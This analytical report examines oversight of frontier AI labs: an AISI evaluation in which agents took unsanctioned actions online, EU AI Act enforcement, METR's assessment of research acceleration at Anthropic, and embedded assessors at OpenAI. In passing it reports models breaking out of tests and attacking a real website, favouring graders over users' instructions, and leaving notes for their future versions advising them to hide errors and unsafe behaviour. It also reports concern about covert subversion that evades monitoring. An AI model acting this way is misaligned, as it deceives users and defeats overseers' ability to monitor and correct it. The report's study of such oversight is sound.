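| Faulty instructions contributed | AISI admits the fault | The instructions, and the number of runs affected |
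| No harm resulted | AISI says that it contacted GitHub, the site where much of the activity took place, and others affected | Those organisations' own records |

OpenAI's account is weaker confirmation than it looks, because OpenAI attributes the findings to AISI and does not mention checking them against its own records. AISI and GitHub sensibly removed material the agents had left on the site, but this also removed some of the public evidence.

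The published counts allow a rough comparison of the models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. If AISI divided those runs evenly, each of the five had about nine. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of taking no unsanctioned actions in nine independent runs, so the five models' clean records are only modest reassurance. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents reused material that an earlier agent had left online.

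AISI wrote that it had "strong safety practices" and had found the problem through its own procedures. It took up to three days to notice the problem, and outsiders must rely on AISI's own account of how well its other procedures work. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently, although the two had not yet agreed on the review's scope. METR's findings would be more useful if AISI gave METR the full records and could not edit its report.

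Private evaluators can make similar mistakes. On 29 July, Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI, told OpenAI that a supposedly offline exercise had been connected to the internet. A model had attacked a real website whose address happened to match that of a fictional target.

### The Commission's legal powers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU. Those with the most advanced models must tell the European Commission about them, and must assess and reduce the risks. The Commission's AI Office oversees this work, and its first choice of tool is private "technical compliance dialogues", according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these dialogues fail, the Commission can demand information, test a model, require a company to reduce its risks, restrict the model's availability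 in the EU or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines.

According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

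To test a model, the Commission issues a decision that sets a deadline and specifies the access it wants. It can ask for source code, model weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during a test. The English text on EUR-Lex allows "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and more if necessary. Few voluntary agreements give evaluators nearly as much access.

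The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. This addresses the conflict of interest that arises when AI companies pay their own evaluators, but it could also count against many of the most experienced evaluators, who learned their skills by working with developers.

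Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases, it can order temporary measures before opening proceedings if the available evidence suggests a breach.

Little of the evidence will be public. The Commission may not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information that it obtains in proceedings, and the right to see the file belongs to the accused company. Still, companies have less control over what stays secret than they do under a contractual right to redact. The Commission can require a company to justify each redaction and describe what it removed, and can overrule the company if the information is not confidential or the interest in disclosing it is strong enough.

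### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission began with requests for information in August 2026. In one set, it asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the private dialogues, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In these requests, the Commission must warn companies that they can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

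The Commission did not name the recipients of the AI Office's first requests for information, and published accounts differ on the date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler is probably more reliable because he represents AI providers. In October, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the rules had already forced companies to hand over information but declined to give details, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

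At a conference in Dublin in October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacking incidents. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Both companies had replied by early December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

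Any such case may depend on whether the AI Act covers a model that a company is still testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the law, say it does not. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the law starts to apply if a model gets out of a test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

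The official's reading would let the Commission punish a company after an escape, but might not let it inspect a badly isolated test beforehand. Under the second argument, the Commission might also be able to act on the company's precautions. Courts may have to decide between the two interpretations. Until they do, the Commission's strongest powers are least certain at the stage when the summer's incidents happened.

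### The risks of relying on one body

Governments can change what their evaluators look for. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States renamed its own institute a few months later, replacing "safety" with "standards and innovation". A government may have good reasons for new priorities, but if its evaluator is the only one, the subjects it drops may go untested. President Trump has put pressure on the European Commission by accusing the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

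Legal powers do not fully remove the need for goodwill, either. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut access to two powerful models in June 2026 to comply with a US national security order. After American export controls, it took the EU months to get a chance to test Mythos, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. If a US order forbids a company to share a model and an EU order requires it to, the Commission can keep the model off the European market but still would not know what the model could do.

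The AI Office also has only about 125 staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. A small office has reason to prefer cooperative companies. Virkkunen said that some developers had not received the August safety requests because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This may have used staff efficiently, but outsiders cannot tell whether those developers gave better answers or were just easier to deal with.

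Errors are the hardest problem to solve in private. AISI's agents left traces on other people's systems, so outsiders had some chance of noticing them. If AISI wrongly concluded that a model's safeguards were sound, the mistake would leave no such traces, and only people with the same access could find it.

Legislators provide one check on the institute. In 2024 a House of Commons committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had denied the institute access to models before release, and called on the government to name any that had. This scrutiny can expose a lack of access or money, but few politicians could find a flaw in a test of a model's hacking ability.

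The British and American institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In joint testing, a partner can catch a faulty instruction or an implausible score without any secret becoming public. It is less likely to question a practice that both institutes share, and AISI says that the internet access and disabled safeguards behind its July incident were common in the field.

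If evaluators published their methods, more people could question such habits. AISI has released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for others to use and criticise. An institute can also explain how it isolates and scores a test while keeping the questions secret. To check the results as well, a government could give a second security-cleared team the records from a random sample of confidential tests and publish how often the two teams disagreed. The sample would have to include tests that found nothing wrong, because any danger the first team missed would be among them.

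## METR's assessment of AI research speed at Anthropic

A company can keep an evaluator's evidence confidential just as a government can. From August to October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with far more internal data than outside evaluators usually get. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

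Research speed matters for safety because AI systems that help build better ones could start a cycle called recursive self-improvement, in which each generation speeds up work on the next. Dangerous abilities might then appear before anyone had prepared for them.

### What METR could see

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, and figures on training compute (the computing power used to train models), training efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They also saw internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics, which were fixed in advance and excluded particularly sensitive ones.

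Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more than they did about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably made an 11-week assessment possible, but it also meant that the company being assessed supplied both the data and some of the analysis.

In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. For the newest models, METR therefore seems to have relied largely on Anthropic's own test scores.

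ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, as usual. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Evidence of rapid progress might please investors but alarm regulators, and it fit poorly with Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down. It is therefore hard to say which result would have suited the company.

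Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's public report. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then decided which non-public material to release.

### The estimate of 1.9

METR's main published figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The calculation compares two rates of growth:

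*acceleration = index points gained per year since October 2025 / index points gained per year before then*

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index had previously risen by 10 points a year, it would now be rising by 19, with an interval of 15 to 28. At that rate, Anthropic would make almost two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

The figure changes considerably with the data and the method.

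| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main calculation from the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 |
| Range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all the evidence it saw | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

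The lowest figure, 1.1, lies well outside the 95% confidence interval. The interval shows how much chance could move the result if the method is sound, but it doesn't account for the risk of choosing the wrong method. An analyst has to decide, for instance, which benchmarks to count and where the old trend ends. An analyst who preferred the method that gives 1.1 would find hardly any acceleration.

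The drop to 1.4 that Lorica reports with other developers' models may mean that Anthropic sped up more than its rivals, perhaps because it made better use of AI in its research. Part of Anthropic's gain may also have come from catching up with them, which is usually easier than doing something first. In either case, the 1.9 figure describes one company and should not be taken as the pace of the whole industry.

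The figure also depends on the rate of progress in the earlier period, and METR warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate in the example above was 13 points a year instead of 10, a rise of 19 points would be an acceleration of only about 1.5 times. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so METR was less sure that Anthropic's models were improving as quickly at broader, less clearly defined work.

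METR also gave reasons the estimate might be too low. Some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated how much a new model could do in practice.

Outsiders cannot fully repeat the calculation because it includes models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had reported the figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it added newer, unreleased models. METR called three of these Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

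The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. If he is right, the strongest published evidence of a lasting acceleration is a set of scores that the public has to take on trust from Anthropic and METR.

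### Why METR credits AI

METR first considered whether more computing power could explain a faster pace of research at Anthropic. The company had been adding training compute for years, so compute could explain a faster pace only if it had started growing more quickly. METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

The remaining explanations include better training methods, better data, more researchers, and AI tools that help those researchers. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and the 80% refers to the extra speed, AI added 80% of the old pace and everything else added 20%. METR was much less confident in this division than in its finding about compute.

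Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and was not yet making the most important advances by itself. They also described early signs that this could soon change. METR found no shortage of computing power, data or new ideas that would clearly stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this finding, because it had changed its mind about these limits several times as it received more detailed information.

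Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity were far higher than METR's estimate for the company. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In a more formal survey of 130 employees in March, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, which Anthropic thought somewhat high, according to The Decoder.

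METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make a company equally fast. A simple calculation illustrates the second point. Suppose AI makes some of the steps in a research project 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. Then

*overall speed-up = 1 / (share of time on unchanged steps + share of time on faster steps / 12)*

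| Share of the original time spent on steps that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 5.7 times |

An honest and accurate answer of 12 could therefore mean almost no acceleration or a great deal. METR correctly wrote that the interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling, but they were also consistent with many other results.

METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration, according to thezvi. It had reason for doubt, since research usually gets harder as the easier discoveries run out, and AI progress has depended heavily on more computing power. The team's change of mind suggests that it found the internal evidence persuasive. Most of the METR staff on the project accepted the estimate of about two, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement and uncertainty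 within the team.

### What Anthropic had told the public

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) had already reviewed the chapter making that argument, and said in May that it did not adequately support the conclusion.

In a new risk report published in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

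Anthropic showed METR a private version of the same report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration factor was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true factor was above two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

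Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, but it would also have been consistent with an estimate of 1.2, so readers could not tell how close the company thought it was to two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", which nobody could have concluded from the public version alone.

"Twice as fast" can have two meanings. Anthropic's August report compared the company's research with what it would achieve without AI, whereas METR's main estimate compares recent progress with earlier progress. Suppose the pace has doubled, but would have risen to only 1.2 times the old pace without the additional help from AI. That help then makes research 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure, perhaps above two. A safety policy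 that uses a doubling as a threshold needs to specify which comparison applies.

METR published its findings on the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the models become dangerous.

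Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy, and thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her comment, which thezvi quotes, gave her personal view and made a stronger claim than the companion review.

### Conclusions without the evidence

On 14 October, while the assessment was under way, METR published a statement of its approach to such work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR proposed that developers should allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that evaluators should be open about redactions and limits on access. METR's November report refers to the statement and shows why it helps to distinguish between a verifier's conclusion, the evidence, and the fact that a company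 has removed material.

| What a reader may see | In METR's November report | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely | Act on it, if the reader trusts METR |
| The fact of redaction | METR disclosed it and listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss | Judge how much depends on trust, and ask for what is missing |
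| The evidence | Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative | Check only the part that remains |

Many confidential evaluations give the public none of the three, so METR's report was unusually open by comparison. The second row is useful because readers can compare it with a statement in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That report stated that, except where the text noted it, none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. The comparison shows that readers must take more of the November findings on trust. Without the two statements, the reports might seem equally well supported.

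But METR wrote that it could not clearly describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. The redactions also limited how it could express its more detailed estimates. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible limits on further progress, so readers cannot see why METR changed its mind about them.

METR acknowledged that its report was not transparent about the evidence and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. It said this was because much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers lose much more by seeing only one team's interpretation of evidence about which experts can reasonably disagree than they would if a trustworthy verifier were reporting a single clear measurement.

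METR had published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, and readers could choose the one they found most reasonable. In the Anthropic assessment, readers can compare some of the benchmark calculations in this way, but not the evidence that most influenced METR's conclusion.

### Anthropic's defence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day the report appeared. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said details of what was driving the acceleration were "commercially sensitive", and that publishing them could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and said the company was still weighing it.

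The roadmap argument is serious. If Anthropic has found especially effective ways to use AI in research, a detailed account could help every competitor, including those that take fewer precautions. Anthropic also did not use its rights to suppress the overall result. It let METR announce that research had sped up, which might encourage rivals to use more AI, and that its August report had understated the acceleration. A company that wanted only to avoid embarrassment would probably have removed the second finding.

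Still, the argument justifies some redactions better than others. Disclosing a training method could help a rival directly, while disclosing a rough range for how much one cause contributed would usually help much less. Commercial and safety reasons also favour removing much of the same material, so outsiders cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction. Anthropic could have given a separate reason for each redaction, as the European Commission can require companies to do in its proceedings.

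Anthropic could also commit now to reviewing the redactions after a year or two, because some of the evidence will become less sensitive as methods spread or go out of date. METR's researchers could each publish their own estimate of the acceleration to show how much they disagreed, if Anthropic allowed figures that precise.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", covering the speed of its progress and its position under the scaling policy. That report could restore some of the missing evidence, but it would still be a company's account of itself. The two versions of the August report are a reason for someone with access to the private data to check the new report. METR is well placed to do that for the period up to the end of October.

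### Whether a second verifier would help

Another evaluator could examine the same evidence without making it public, so the roadmap argument is a much weaker objection to this solution. Involving a second evaluator would add some risk of a leak, but far less than publication would. A second evaluation would also address METR's main difficulty, because another group might interpret the ambiguous evidence differently. If both groups independently estimated an acceleration by a factor of about two, readers would have good reason to be more confident in that estimate. If the second group estimated 1.2, readers would learn that METR's conclusion depended heavily on judgement.

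A second team adds less confidence if it could make the same mistakes as METR. Suppose METR and the second team each have a 20% chance of being badly wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. But if half of each team's 20% comes from flaws in data that Anthropic supplies to both, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 11%. The second team would still nearly halve the risk, but it could not remove the 10% that comes from Anthropic's data.

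The second team should therefore be able to request raw records and run some of its own tests on the unreleased models, which would require more access than METR had. It should also record its method and estimate before it sees METR's full analysis. The published range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the choice of method can affect the estimate, and a team that already knew METR's answer might, even unintentionally, prefer a method that gave a similar result.

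Someone other than Anthropic should choose the team, as the Gujarat experiment suggests. Few candidates may qualify, since the work requires people who understand frontier research but have no stake in a rival company.

Even with two good evaluators, the public would not see the evidence. Their agreement would give readers more reason to trust the conclusion, but researchers elsewhere still could not spot an explanation that both teams had missed. Legislators could see more if they had the power to demand it. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and a committee could examine the full report in private. Its members would probably need technical advisers to question the analysis. Those advisers would have much the same role as a second verifier, except that Anthropic would not have chosen them.

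## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's assessment at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks and dealt mainly with one question. While it was under way, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised a broader arrangement in which they would take in embedded assessors. These are outside verifiers who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff. By December, OpenAI and one of its assessors were arguing in public about how much access OpenAI had agreed to give.

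### The case for working inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only after training, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before selling it. During that time, a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from its developer's, could tamper with the training of its successor. Detecting this would depend on the company's monitoring, which testers cannot examine if they receive only the finished model.

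Apollo had a stake in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the summer's incidents support it. In the Hugging Face attack, one weak point was the isolation of OpenAI's test environment, which an evaluator with access only to a finished model would not have seen.

### The pledges and the accord

Amodei made his pledge on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, he wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that each developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models behaved as intended. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

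The voluntary White House accord of 29 September is less demanding. In a post that ITPro quotes, OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. A company could arrange such an assessment without showing the assessor much of what its employees see.

When OpenAI named its assessors in November, it cited the accord but not Altman's pledge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed the omission. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he judged that the arrangements plausibly met the accord but fell short of the pledge. He still welcomed them, because nobody had forced OpenAI to let the assessors in.

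While bargaining over what evaluators could publish, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control because they were worried about trade secrets, Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. According to CNA, the companies also feared that evaluators' staff could take what they learned to rivals. The worry is reasonable, since METR, for one, has worked with four competing developers. It justifies limits on copying and on publishing technical details, but not on saying whether a company kept its promises.

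### Accenture at Anthropic

Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan to give evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic said it was still working out many of the details.

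Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Spread evenly, that would be at least $400 million a year between them, several times AISI's annual budget. Not all of it will pay for checks on Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

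On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what would make an embedded evaluator independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions. Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should do no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings.

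Accenture struggles to meet the condition on other business because it also promotes Anthropic's tools. If Faculty's findings delayed a model, Accenture's consultants could lose sales. Neither a fixed fee nor the pooled or government funding that Anthropic favours in the long run would remove this problem, although pooled payment was part of the package that made auditors in Gujarat more honest.

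METR was in talks to take part using its own money. Funding itself avoids the conflict over fees, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, but that does not settle a complaint about personal ties, which are hard to avoid in such a small field. Having several evaluators with different backers would help more. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar point when he warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

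### What OpenAI's four assessors can examine

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models, but OpenAI gave them different tasks and access.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Access covers only agreed claims, models and periods |
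| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then test its monitoring | The scope is smaller than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

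Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, may teach the model to please whoever or whatever gives the rewards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work in which Apollo and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as this training goes on. OpenAI has also reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

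For its pilot, Apollo will send a team of six for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team will get relevant code and data, the results of reinforcement learning with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training). This is much more than most outside evaluators had at the start of the year. If OpenAI had accidentally rewarded a model for hiding a failed test, Apollo could in principle find when that happened, while someone testing only the finished model could at best discover that it hides failed tests.

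METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, query model checkpoints and read monitoring records. In October, METR had suggested that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the quoted words are from OpenAI.

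OpenAI also controls many of the working conditions. Mother Jones reports that in many cases the company approves each member of the outside team. Apollo's staff must use OpenAI's equipment. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, tried out embedded evaluation at OpenAI in the summer. They had to leave their OpenAI devices on the premises, and someone accompanied them while they were on site.

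These rules help with the copy problem that Bluemke and colleagues describe, because they make it hard for an assessor to take a model or a trade secret, but they don't address the edit problem. OpenAI still decides which records to put on the machine, and an assessor who sees only those has little chance of noticing that one is missing.

### Talking to employees

Assessors can notice missing records by asking the employees who made them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She thought only two of the four assessors were really allowed to talk to staff, and said none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

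Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names, and OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Formal conversations go on the record. If an unauthorised employee approaches Apollo, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee cannot be sure of being able to report a problem in confidence.

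Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this after finding the gap in the monitor's records. If the records fell outside the agreed period, OpenAI would have to confirm the engineer's account first.

The rule has a reasonable purpose. An employee may be mistaken or know only part of a story, and a published error could unfairly damage the company. An attestation also commits OpenAI to a precise statement, which is easier to hold against it later than one engineer's remark. But the rule gives OpenAI the most influence when Apollo has only testimony, which is also when an outsider most needs employees to speak freely.

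OpenAI has dismissed three employees, two of whom link the decision to their contact with evaluators. Their allegation does not prove that this was the reason, but the dismissals may make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors either way. California's SB 53 may not protect employees who do, since embedded assessors are not among the people it lets employees report to. A contract could protect them by letting any employee speak to an assessor in confidence and forbidding the company to retaliate.

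### Whether OpenAI can suppress a bad finding

OpenAI's terms for publication were initially very restrictive but have become more generous. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts for pre-release testing. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish anything. Confidential information included the output of unreleased models and the terms of the contract, so a tester might need permission to describe the conditions of its work.

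The summer pilot by METR and Redwood, from 21 July to 11 August, was more useful to OpenAI than to the public. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and gave the company a 61-page report. They had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

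| | Earlier testing contracts | METR and Redwood, summer 2026 | Apollo, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders get | Whatever OpenAI approves in writing | A broad summary | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |
| What OpenAI can remove | Anything it does not approve | Sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence |
| Can the assessor disclose removals? | Not without permission, if the contract terms are confidential | No | Yes, and can explain how they affect its conclusions |

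Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow OpenAI to ask for the removal of confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Some coverage of Apollo's pilot suggests that OpenAI can withhold findings it dislikes, which the terms do not support. UA.News reports that OpenAI can also withhold data from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the data would look bad.

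The coverage does have some basis, however. Evidence of a serious failure will often be confidential as well as embarrassing, because it comes from unreleased models and internal records. OpenAI could then ask Apollo to remove the evidence on the permitted ground of confidentiality, even if its private motive was to avoid embarrassment. Apollo could still publish its conclusion and tell readers that the supporting evidence was missing, much as METR did with its report on Anthropic.

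Attestation is a bigger gap. According to the summary that Apollo posted, OpenAI may not redact something merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo mentions no similar limit on declining an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it weakens the conclusions. Readers would learn that an employee had told Apollo something relevant that OpenAI would not confirm, but not what it was.

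OpenAI's policy on payment is clearer. In 2025 it said that it had offered every outside assessor payment, free use of its models, or both. It also said that some assessors declined and that no payment depended on the results. This meets one of the conditions in the researchers' letter, but a company can still reward a lenient assessor by inviting it back.

### The argument over one training run

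The first serious disagreement became public within three weeks. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) describes posts by Alex Meinke, Apollo's research chief, and a reply from Mark Chen, his counterpart at OpenAI. Meinke wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's entire scope as one part of one model's training. Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

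The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A company's largest reinforcement learning run can produce an enormous amount of data and still be only one part of one model's training. Apollo's work has two stages, and its first report is supposed to cover training incentives, so a narrow start would make sense if the access widened later. Neither man publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell where the limit on access is.

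What Apollo is supposed to assess gives some help in judging how much access it needs. OpenAI lists four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

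Records of one training run are directly relevant to the first claim, at least for that run. They provide almost no information about the third, because internal use takes place elsewhere, often with other models. Nightingale's researchers concluded in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report an inconclusive result.

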